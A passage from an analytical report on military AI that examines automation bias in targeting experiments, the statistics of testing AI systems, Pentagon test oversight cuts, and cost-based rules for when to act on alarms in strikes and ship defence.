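The cadets got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, so they had less need of advice. The gap between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. But the public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The experiment also did not reproduce fatigue, fear or responsibility for a real aircraft. The researchers suggest that military training helps but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

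The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, and keeping a correct answer that the AI has confirmed is not a rejection of its advice. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds for the public, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (702 people with five easy rounds each, 45 per cent of them with advice, would produce about 1,580).

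People deferred to the AI much more often in an experiment on simulated drone strikes. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024) showed participants eight pictures, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol, for about two-thirds of a second apiece. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants it could make mistakes, and its advice was random.

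| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Accuracy could fall below 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing, because the people were better at the task than the robot. If a person is right 65 per cent of the time and a robot disagrees at random, the robot is right in only 35 per cent of the disagreements. Participants who kept their first answer had been more confident in it than those who changed, which suggests that uncertainty made people defer to the robot.

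The results differ partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant, while the West Point figures seem to include rounds in which it agreed. The evidence available to participants probably matters more. The cadets could compare the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide, but the people in the drone simulation had only a fading memory of what they had seen. An analyst checking a truck against full-size video is more like the cadets, while an officer checking a name on a list, with no separate information about the person, is more like the people in the drone simulation. But the researchers didn't select the drone simulation's participants for military expertise or design the task to resemble real targeting.

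Experts can also show automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathologists assessed cases with AI support. It puts the frequency of automation bias at about 7 per cent and finds that the pathologists relied more on the AI under time pressure. They were generally reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right.

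Soldiers' descriptions of their attitudes don't show for certain how they would behave. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But people may not notice how much advice has influenced them. Officers may also support a system they distrust. Lushenko (2023) surveyed officers at two American war colleges for *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* and found that they supported using AI for battlefield decisions with little human oversight more than they trusted it.

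### What a reviewer adds to 85 per cent accuracy

Suppose software judges 1,000 cases with 85 per cent accuracy, making 150 errors. A careful reviewer catches half of them, and a reviewer under time pressure catches one fifth. These shares are invented, but the students with the gauge caught somewhat more than half of the false alarms. The table also includes a case in which the software improves but the reviewer, having come to trust it, still catches only one fifth of its errors.

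| Software's accuracy | Software's errors | Share caught | Errors left | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 150 | One half | 75 | 92.5% |
| 85% | 150 | One fifth | 120 | 88% |
| 90% | 100 | One fifth | 80 | 92% |
| 95% | 50 | One fifth | 40 | 96% |

Time pressure raises the number of remaining errors from 75 to 120. Upgrading the software from 85 to 90 per cent accuracy could also leave slightly more errors, 80 instead of 75, if it made a careful reviewer complacent. This is a realistic concern, because a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied. A big enough improvement in the software still outweighs the loss of vigilance, as the last row shows.

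The figures in the table hold only if reviewers never overrule the software when it is right. If the hurried reviewer wrongly overturned 4 per cent of the 850 correct judgements, the reviewer would add 34 errors and remove only 30. Final accuracy would then be 84.6 per cent, slightly worse than the software alone.

The person who approves strikes usually sees only what the software has flagged. System A, the 85 per cent accurate detector in the earlier example, flagged 290 vehicles, 120 of them civilian, and missed 30 military ones. An officer who catches half of the false alarms leaves 60 civilian vehicles on the list, while one who catches a fifth leaves 96. Neither officer can correct the 30 misses, because those vehicles are not on the list. Checking all 290 flagged vehicles would take almost ten hours at two minutes each, or just over an hour and a half at 20 seconds each.

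### What helps people catch errors

In laboratory studies, people who have worked with an imperfect aid check it more than people who have seen only a perfect one. An army could therefore show operators a system's known errors during training, such as mistaking a farmer's ditch for a trench, as well as its successes. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training, but no experiment there compared trained cadets with untrained ones.

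Telling people how reliable an aid is can also help. In an experiment with an aid for identifying friendly forces, people relied on it more appropriately when the researchers told them its precision. The cadets also took such information into account, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing.

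The way error rates are worded also affects how well people understand them. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 physicians to work out how likely a positive test result was to be correct. The physicians were right in 10 per cent of cases when given probabilities and 46 per cent when given counts of patients. A guard may likewise learn more from "85 of last week's 1,570 alarms were real" than from a detection rate and a false-alarm rate.

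More detail doesn't always help, though. Wickens and Colcombe added a "maybe" level to their collision warning and found no overall benefit. Displaying a model's confidence can even do harm if that confidence is badly calibrated, as it was in the US Air Force's experimental target-recognition program.

Having people record their own judgement before they see the machine's is not a sufficient safeguard. Participants in the drone simulation did this, and most still gave way when the robot disagreed. It does create a record of disagreements, which an organisation could use to send those cases to a second reviewer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They note that similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but nobody seems to have tested them in decisions about using force.

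Other measures are still proposals or lack published results. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, calls for mandatory human verification of lethal actions, reports after each operation on where AI failed, and independent boards to investigate failures. According to Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Palantir has upgraded the Maven Smart System since the Minab strike so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. It is not publicly known how many outdated records the upgrade catches.

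### The dispute over human approval

Former American commanders generally defend AI as a way to give people better information. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose, in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, that his staff used to leave much of the information they collected unexamined because they had too few analysts. He favours using AI to help select targets. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports targeting from AI that controls it by whether commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force".

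Critics doubt that people using military AI have enough time and information to exercise judgement. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a fighter pilot who overlooks a civilian aircraft in a list of targets sent rapidly by an accompanying drone.

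The pace in Iran supports this concern but doesn't prove it. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said American forces used AI to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, an average of one every three minutes. But many officers worked at the same time and may have prepared some targets long before, so the average doesn't measure how long anyone spent checking a particular target.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues that when a model bases its answer on thousands of data points, a person can't go through them all to find out whether the answer is wrong. A reviewer can sometimes check the answer without doing so. For example, someone with a current picture of a building can see whether it has a playground without knowing how the software classified it. But there is no such simple check for a name on Lavender's list.

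According to a CNN report described by Keating, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran because an analyst using AI had wrongly concluded that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when somebody discovered the error. Keating calls this an apparent textbook case of automation bias, which is plausible, but it is not publicly known how the analyst used the AI. It is not known who found the mistake either, so the incident could also show human review working, though only just in time.

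Sometimes the weakness lies in commanders' orders rather than reviewers' psychology. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to check Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and attribute the system's use to the levels of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. Abraham's sources, however, described 20-second checks. If an army's procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, training individual reviewers to be sceptical will achieve little, because their commanders have already decided how much checking to allow.

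## Testing and the evidence that a system is mature

To decide how much checking to allow, a commander needs to know how often the system is wrong at the task and in the place where the unit will use it. Developers often instead provide a number showing how far the system has progressed from the initial idea.

### The nine-step readiness scale

NASA devised technology readiness levels in the 1970s for spacecraft, and armed forces now apply them to many kinds of equipment. The right-hand column uses a hypothetical truck detector for drones as an example.

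| Level | General meaning | Truck detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Researchers find that software can learn to recognise vehicles |
| 2 | Concept formulated | Engineers propose using it on drone video |
| 3 | Concept shown to work | A model labels trucks in a few sample pictures |
| 4 | Component tested in a laboratory | The model runs on archived video |
| 5 | Component tested in a relevant environment | It runs on new video of a training area |
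| 6 | Prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment | A drone flies over the training area with the model on board |
| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in an operational environment | A deployed unit tries it out |
| 8 | Complete system qualified by tests | The final version passes its tests |
| 9 | System proven in operations | Units have used it successfully on missions |

A learned model's level on the scale holds only for one task, one data environment and one version of the model. The scale suits a radio better, because once a radio has worked in combat, another one from the same factory will probably work too. Suppose the truck detector reaches level 9 over desert and the army then sends it to a snowy forest. Nobody has shown that it works there, so for that use it is back at about level 4, although its code hasn't changed. If developers retrain it on forest pictures, the new version has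 no combat record and may do worse in the desert than the old one.

The levels also don't measure error rates. A developer can claim level 7 after one successful demonstration. The US Air Force's experimental target-recognition program did well until the sensor changed, and one demonstration would not have exposed that weakness.

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose judging military AI on five further criteria: whether the system follows commanders' intentions and the rules of engagement, whether test results justify confidence in it, who oversees it and its later versions, whether its data suit the mission, and whether its users are ready for it. A system would have to meet a minimum standard on each, so high accuracy couldn't make up for untrained operators. But Browne and Bailey don't set those minimums, and they accept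 that the first criterion is partly a matter of judgement. A simpler improvement would be to write the test conditions next to the readiness level, as in "level 7 for trucks in daylight over desert, version 4".

### How many trials a claim needs

A detector that gets 17 of 20 trials right scores 85 per cent, but chance may have made that score higher or lower than its true accuracy. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true figure in about 95 of every 100 tests.

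| Trials | Observed score | True figure could plausibly be |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 100 | 85% | 77% to 91% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 83% to 87% |

After 20 trials, the detector's true error rate might be anywhere from one in 20 to one in three. Halving the width of that range takes roughly four times as many trials.

Testers often want to show that a system reaches at least some minimum. In the simplest such test, they run a fixed number of trials and allow no failures. If the system's true reliability, here meaning its chance of getting any one trial right, is R, its chance of getting n independent trials right in a row is R multiplied by itself n times. A system that is right 85 per cent of the time will get through 19 trials without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time. If a system does get through them, testers can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that it is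 at least 85 per cent reliable. For a confidence level C, the number of trials is:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and testers round the result up. For 85 per cent reliability, the formula gives ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.85), or 18.4, so testers need 19 trials. The last column of the next table shows what happens if testers allow one failure.

| Reliability to show (95% confidence) | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure allowed |
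|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Good systems often fail a short test that allows no failures. A system that is 95 per cent reliable, well above the requirement, would pass the 19-trial test only 38 per cent of the time. Developers can also abuse the test by starting again after each failure. A system that is exactly 85 per cent reliable has a 37 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so testers have to count every attempt.

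The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred frames of one truck are closer to one trial than to 300. Testing a detector on 300 different trucks, all filmed on clear days, measures its performance only on clear days. If testers spread 300 trials evenly over six combinations of weather and viewing angle and see no failures, they can claim 99 per cent reliability for that mix of conditions, but only about 94 per cent for any one combination, which had just 50 trials.

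This kind of sampling does not work for rare events. If one intruder a year crosses a stretch of border, an army would have to detect every intruder for 19 years to show a detection rate of at least 85 per cent. It can stage intrusions instead, but its soldiers may not move like a real intruder, such as a former gymnast who has planned his route for weeks. The rate of false warnings of nuclear attack is even harder to establish. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a warning system raises fewer than one a century, a force would have to run it unchanged for about 300 years without a false warning.

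### The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It covers developmental testing, which checks whether a system meets its design and helps engineers improve it. Operational testing, in which the intended users try the system under realistic conditions, comes later.

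The guidebook treats hand-written rules, like those in the older Patriot and Aegis systems, as ordinary software and concentrates on models that learn from examples. Testers can fly an aircraft at a few speeds and heights and estimate its behaviour in between, because that behaviour usually changes smoothly, and they know from physics to take care near the speed of sound. They have no theory to predict where a recognition model will suddenly change its answer. The model may classify two pictures correctly but get a third picture between them wrong. The usual statistical test designs therefore tend to make such models look more predictable than they are.

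For this reason the department wants testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. They can estimate the average by sampling. For the worst case, they search for failures, using each result to choose the next test. Software might darken a picture of a truck slightly and, if the score drops, darken it further or add haze. This can expose a dangerous weakness in an afternoon, but the failures it finds can't go into the formula above, because a deliberate search shows that a failure is possible, not how often it will occur.

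Choosing the wrong measure can spoil a system before anyone tests it. In the guidebook's hypothetical example, a contract for a chemical weapons detector rewards only a high detection rate. Developers will then train the model to avoid misses above almost all else, and it may raise so many false alarms that troops can't use it. The department advises testers to find out what developers are trying to maximise and to warn the programme's managers if that goal doesn't match the mission.

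The guidebook spreads the checks over the whole programme:

| Stage | What testers look at |
|---|---|
| Before choosing a design | Whether enough suitable data exist, whether the vehicle or aircraft can power and cool the computer, and whether people can do their share of the task |
| During development | Whether labels are right and data cover the mission, how the model does on data kept out of training, and how people and the whole system perform together |
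| Before the operational test | Unexplained behaviour, large effects from small changes in conditions, and whether operators can notice and stop a fault |
| Before full production and fielding | Results of the operational test, remaining risks, and plans for maintaining and retesting the system |
| In service | Whether changes in the system call for new tests |

Lack of access is a practical obstacle for testers at several of these stages. Standard contract terms on "data" and "software" may not cover the training data or the model itself, so a government that accepts them too quickly can end up with a system its own testers can't examine.

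The Department of Defense calls for regression testing of updates, which means repeating old tests to check that a change hasn't broken something. It wants these tests to cover the worst case as well as the average, since an update can raise a model's average score while creating a new blind spot. Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, a separate directive also requires evidence that the force can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

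A programme that followed this advice would probably have caught many of the faults described in earlier sections. However, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit of the Pentagon's testing policies, notes that such guidance is generally not binding. The guidebook also calls the testing of generative AI a discipline "still in its infancy" and leaves most of the subject to a later edition, but American forces were using a language model in a war a year after the guidebook appeared.

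### What the Pentagon's test office found

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to judge independently whether new weapons work. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, covers the year to September 2025. Its totals include every kind of weapon, from torpedoes to body armour, so they measure the state of testing rather than the quality of military AI.

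The office reviewed the testing of 26 systems and judged it adequate for 16, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four, about the same proportions as in the previous nine years. One reason for the low ratings was that forces had begun fielding some systems without any operational test. Another was that some of the systems tested differed from those the troops received, which is a particular danger with software that changes every few weeks.

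| Verdict | Year to September 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective in its missions | 4 of 11 (36%) | 53% |
| Suitable (reliable, safe and usable) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 48% |
| Survivable under attack, including cyberattack | 6 of 12 (50%) | 30% |

The apparent sharp decline between the first two rows may be due to chance, because the numbers are small. If the 11 cases are treated as a random sample, four out of 11 is compatible with a true figure anywhere from 15 to 65 per cent, a range that includes 53 per cent. It is more worrying that the office couldn't reach a full verdict in ten of its 28 evaluations because early tests had not produced enough data.

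The report's Aerosol Vapor Chemical Agent Detector resembles the guidebook's imaginary detector. After trials, the manufacturer changed its algorithms to detect more and raise fewer false alarms. In July 2025 DOT&E stopped overseeing the programme because its development had stabilised, although the retests needed for an accurate evaluation were unfinished. The decision may have been reasonable for a mature design, but the independent office won't be the one to judge whether the new software solved the problem.

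### Fewer people to check

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. It had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order left it with 30, which had risen to 45 by January 2026. An appendix to GAO's audit of the changes shows that the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021.

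GAO published that audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), on 30 June. The staff who assess individual weapons told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

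Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) explains that the list is shorter partly because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office had decided that others no longer needed oversight. But the list shrank by only about a third, while the authorised civilian staff fell by almost two-thirds, even after the partial recovery. The closed units included the one that dealt with emerging technologies. The office was also overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition, and its staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid legally required tests.

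Military Times rightly adds that the auditors found a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon passing testing. Such a case would be hard to find with fewer people looking. The test office's annual report already includes one small example of a missed check. In August 2025, the office could not observe a cyber assessment of the Pentagon's cloud office software because it was short of staff.

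Outsiders can now see less of this work. By 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth from Democrats on the armed services committees, published by Senator Warren's office (2026). They quote a law that requires an unclassified version for Congress, and argue that Congress always meant the public to see it. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) brought the removal wider attention, and the watchdog group POGO has put copies of the reports online.

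### The dispute over speed

Hegseth defended the cuts as a way to remove redundant work and save $300 million a year. They also fit a wider policy he described in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that fighting with old equipment is riskier than buying new equipment before it is perfect.

There is a good case for fielding AI systems faster. In June 2025 GAO found that major weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, two years longer than in 2019. Few AI models stay current for even one year. Delays can also be deadly. In 1991, the Patriot's corrected software reached Dhahran the day after a Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers there.

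*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy from January 2026 that requires the department to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements that are not set by law. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the one-month target and called for reliable and controllable AI, but it did not make any office responsible for ensuring this or direct any money to it.

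Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers deserved to go, but they object that the Pentagon has sped up adoption without building the means to evaluate what it adopts. In May 2026 it increased the number of approved suppliers of advanced models on its most secret networks from one to eight, without matching growth in test staff or facilities. Kane and Chaudhry expect the 30-day rule to defeat its own purpose, because operators who don't know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it. That may happen, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that some operators will instead trust it too much.

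In a benchmark cited to show how unreliable such models can be, models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from early 2025, and developers have since replaced the models it tested, so the figures are of little use in judging what the Pentagon was buying in August 2026. This tends to support the argument that evaluation has to keep pace with the release of new models.

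Thirty days may be enough for 2,995 trials. At ten minutes each, they would take about 500 hours, which three or four teams could manage in a month, but only if they already had the scenarios, the correct answers and the trained staff on the day the model came out. Those trials would also cover only one task, and a language model that summarises reports, searches databases and drafts plans needs a separate set for each.

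Correcting a system while it is in use works well when users can see its errors. Project Maven probably improved quickly in 2017 partly because analysts could look at the video and see a box around the wrong thing. This approach works badly for a missed intruder or a wrongly listed building, because people may not notice the error until it has done harm. A policy that set the same 30 days for a tool that drafts emails and a tool that ranks targets would ignore this difference.

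Skipping tests doesn't remove the faults they would have found. GAO observes that programmes often blame testing for delays when it has only exposed an unrealistic plan. It recommends involving testers earlier and testing in short cycles, which could make development faster as well as safer. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations but had carried out none of them by August 2026, according to Senator Warren's office.

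### Simulation, staged release and monitoring

Simulation is the cheapest way to run thousands of trials, and it can include events that no test range can reproduce, such as a mass missile attack. DOT&E regards it as essential because live tests of every combat scenario are impossible. But 2,995 perfect simulated trials show 99.9 per cent reliability only in the simulator. A planner that doesn't account for clouds will pass if the simulator has none. Testers therefore have to compare the simulation with physical tests, and that work is often underfunded. In the year to September 2025, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy because they lacked the resources to validate simulations. Some recent programmes for electronic warfare at sea had only two validated models of enemy threats to test against.

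Staged release limits the damage from faults that tests have missed. An army could first run a new version silently alongside the old one and have analysts examine the cases where they disagree, though this won't reveal errors that both versions make. It could then give the new version to one company. If that company's analysts checked 50 independent answers a day, they would reach 299 in six days. However, the first users may be keener and better supported than later ones, and the enemy will not yet have had time to adapt. Trials also carry risks. During the US Navy's drone-boat tests, a captain was thrown into the water.

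A designer can also build in a fallback, an approach the guidebook calls runtime assurance. A monitor watches the learned model and switches to a simpler, more dependable program when the input looks unfamiliar or the output looks wrong. A drone might then follow a fixed route home instead of one chosen by the model. The monitor and the switch can also fail, so testers have to check them too.

Monitoring in service comes closest to dealing with change, and the Defense Science Board (2024) called for testing to continue after a system is bought. How reliably monitoring detects a change depends on how many answers people check. Suppose a detector's accuracy falls from 85 to 75 per cent in winter. Analysts check 20 answers a week and raise a warning if 13 or fewer are right. Before the drop, this limit would give an unnecessary warning about one week in 50. After it, they would notice the drop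 in only about one week in five. If they checked 100 answers a week and raised a warning at 77 or fewer, unnecessary warnings would be about as rare, and they would notice the drop in roughly seven weeks in ten.

These checks also need reliable ground truth, but after an air strike the only record may be a damage report by the unit that chose the target. To find what the system missed, analysts have to check some cases it didn't flag.

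### Britain's approach

Someone has to be responsible for monitoring an AI system. Britain's Ministry of Defence addresses this in JSP 936, its November 2024 directive on dependable AI. The directive covers the whole life of an AI system and requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers who answer for its responsible use. At least on paper, someone is therefore responsible when a system is updated or moved to a new theatre.

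The United States has relied more on an outside examiner, an office that must by law report to Congress. JSP 936 is the ministry's own policy and creates no such examiner. An officer responsible for a system knows it well and can act quickly, but may be under pressure to get it into service. An independent tester is freer to report bad results, as long as it has enough staff to attend the tests.

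## How much reliance a given accuracy justifies

Tests can establish how often a system is wrong, but whether that error rate is acceptable depends on what users do with its alarms. A force might sensibly send a patrol to check an alarm that is probably false, yet refuse to fire even when an alarm is probably real. A simple way to make such choices is to compare the harm from each kind of error, weighted by its likelihood.

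### A rule for acting on an alarm

Suppose an alarm has a probability p of being real. Acting on it does harm if it is false, and ignoring it does harm if it is real:

- Expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- Expected cost of ignoring = p × cost of a miss

The "cost of a false alarm" here means the harm from acting on it. Acting is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which is the case if:

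p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of the rule, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the short form used here. The costs can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness. It can be rational to act on something that is probably untrue. For example, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost it far more than an annoyed customer.

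If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, the required probability that a contact is hostile is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90 per cent. That is hard to reach when real targets are rare. Systems like the radar in the earlier examples flag 85 per cent of hostile contacts and 15 per cent of harmless ones. If one contact in 100 is hostile, three independent alarms make a contact only 65 per cent likely to be hostile, by Bayes' rule, and a fourth raises this to 91 per cent. Four fully independent systems would therefore have to flag a contact to reach the 90 per cent threshold. All four would flag only 52 per cent of real targets, so the force would not strike almost half of them.

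The next table repeats the calculation for other cost ratios, with the same system and the same base rate of 1 per cent.

| Cost of a false alarm : cost of a miss | Required probability | Independent alarms needed | Real targets that set off all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 10% | 2 | 72% |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 3 | 61% |
| 9 : 1 | 90% | 4 | 52% |
| 99 : 1 | 99% | 6 | 38% |
| 999 : 1 | 99.9% | 7 | 32% |

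These numbers hold only if the systems are fully independent, which is rare. If half of each system's false alarms have a common cause, the probability that a contact is hostile can't rise above 12 per cent, however many systems agree. Other intelligence is usually a better way to reach 90 per cent. If it already puts the probability at just over 61 per cent, a single alarm is enough to raise it to 90.

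The rule works only with calibrated probabilities, as *To do or not to do* (2021) warns. A calibrated model can still mislead when the base rate changes. Suppose half of a detector's training pictures showed a missile launcher, and it gives a 95 per cent probability that a new picture shows one. If the new picture comes from a district where only one picture in 100 shows a launcher, Elkan's correction for the base rate reduces that probability to about 16 per cent. The correction assumes that launchers and other objects look the same as they did in training, which may not be true on a battlefield.

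The rule also applies to each alarm separately, so a good average can hide bad decisions. A list of 1,000 names with a precision of 90 per cent might contain 800 people who are each 98 per cent likely to be militants and 200 who are each 58 per cent likely. Striking everyone on it would kill 100 people who were not militants, 84 of them from the smaller group, where no strike would meet the requirement. Israeli staff who checked a sample of Lavender's list produced one figure for the whole list, which can't show whether it contained such a group.

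### What the rule leaves out

Nobody can measure how many missed militants are as bad as one dead bystander. The commander, the soldiers the militant might attack and the bystander's family would give different answers. But the rule can still be used in reverse, to infer judgements that people have made without stating them. An officer who strikes when a target is 85 per cent likely to be genuine is treating a wrongful strike as less than six times as bad as a missed target.

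Costs are also easy to count inconsistently. Elkan found this mistake in a published set of bank-loan data, whose cost table measured some outcomes as losses and others as forgone profits. A military staff would make the same mistake if it counted a missed launcher as ten lives lost and a destroyed launcher as ten lives saved, since these are the same ten lives. If the staff gave a wrongful strike a cost of 90, this double counting would lower the required probability from 90 to 82 per cent.

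The rule is also limited because it compares acting now only with doing nothing, when it is often possible to look again. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a study for the US research organisation CNA, describes a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and thought they might be burying a bomb. The crew didn't have to fire at once, so they moved to look from another angle and saw that the diggers were children.

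Waiting is valuable because a strike is irreversible. A crew that holds fire can usually attack later, so holding fire risks only the harm the target may do in the meantime and its possible escape. Planners who count the target's full value as the loss from holding fire will set the required probability too low.

The rule also leaves out legal limits. If a commander thought that missing an enemy leader was nine times as bad as killing a stranger, the required probability would be 10 per cent, and strikes at that probability would kill about nine strangers for every leader. The law of armed conflict forbids this whatever value the commander puts on the leader. The scale of a campaign matters too, because even a small error rate adds up over many strikes. A force that struck 1,000 targets in a day, each 90 per cent likely to be genuine, should expect about 100 wrongful strikes.

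### The same accuracy in four uses

The table applies the rule to a system that is 85 per cent accurate on both real and harmless cases, treating each alarm separately.

| Use | Cost of acting on a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Time to check | Can the force undo the action? | 85 per cent accuracy is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting imagery for analysts | A few minutes' work | A target stays hidden | Hours or days | Yes | Useful |
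| Defending a ship against missiles | A wasted interceptor, or a friendly or civilian aircraft | Possibly the ship and its crew | Seconds to a minute or two | Not after a hit | Marginal |
| Striking a target among civilians | Dead civilians | The target survives, often until a later attempt | Often hours or days, but minutes if troops are under fire | No | Far too low |
| Warning of nuclear attack | Possibly a nuclear war | Weapons and leaders lost before they can respond | About 15 minutes | Not after a launch | Far too low |

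Software that sorts imagery can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. In the earlier radar example, the software cut checking time by more than four-fifths. But it missed 15 of the 100 targets, so a careful unit would also check a sample of the contacts it didn't flag.

This holds only while a flag is used just as a reason to look further. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute described how the Israeli military used language models to translate intercepted Arabic. By her account, which draws on an Associated Press investigation, a model took something like "payment" to mean "payload", which put people on a target list, though somebody caught the error. A mistranslation wastes a few minutes when an analyst is only deciding which conversations to read, but it could get someone killed when the translation itself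 puts them on the list.

### Defending a ship

A missile skimming the waves at just under the speed of sound might appear over a ship's radar horizon 25 to 30 kilometres away and arrive about a minute and a half later. Faster missiles leave less time. The crew can't send anyone to look, and the harm from failing to stop a real missile is severe, so the rule for when to fire can favour firing at contacts that are probably harmless.

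The probability of a missile needed to favour firing depends heavily on what else the contact could be. Suppose that a missile left alone would kill 20 people on average, allowing for the ship's other defences. If the only alternative is a jet with two people aboard, the contact must have at least a 2 ÷ (2 + 20), or 9 per cent, chance of being a missile. If the alternative is an airliner with 200 aboard, the threshold is 91 per cent. During a raid in which one contact in ten is a missile, a single alarm means a 39 per cent chance that the contact is a missile. The rule then favours firing if the alternative is the jet, even though the contact is probably the jet. It favours holding fire if the alternative is the airliner. On a quiet day, when perhaps one contact in 1,000 is a missile, the same alarm means a chance of about half of one per cent, and the rule favours holding fire in both cases.

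Most captains would try to improve the odds before accepting the first of those answers, and they often can. They can call the aircraft by radio, compare its course with the flight schedule, turn the ship, jam the missile's radar or launch decoys. These steps let the crew hold fire a little longer. Because they harm nobody, a 5 per cent probability is enough to justify them, and a system with 85 per cent accuracy is useful for triggering them.

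This accuracy is too low for automatic fire wherever friendly or civilian aircraft may be nearby. A captain who switches on automatic fire decides in advance about every contact that appears until someone switches it off. Blanchard and Bruun note that legal judgements made before activation may no longer hold if the surroundings change or the weapon stays active for long. The accuracy is also too low for the system to be a ship's only means of detection. If ten missiles came and detection failures were independent, the system would detect all ten only 20 per cent of the time.

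### Strikes among civilians and the law

The main legal rules for a strike are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 sets out precautions in attack, which Queguiner reviews in the International Review of the Red Cross. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires them to treat that person as one. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for places that civilians normally use, such as schools. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the duty to verify binding on all states under customary law.

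These articles contain no percentage, mainly because what is feasible varies so much. When Algeria joined the treaty, it declared that it understood "feasible" to depend on the circumstances, information and means available at the time, according to the text on the treaty database of WIPO, a United Nations agency. Other states have made similar declarations. A patrol under fire may have one glimpse of a gunman at a window, while a headquarters may have two weeks and a choice of drones. If both are 90 per cent sure of their target, the patrol may have done all it could, but the headquarters may have broken the law by skipping an hour-long check.

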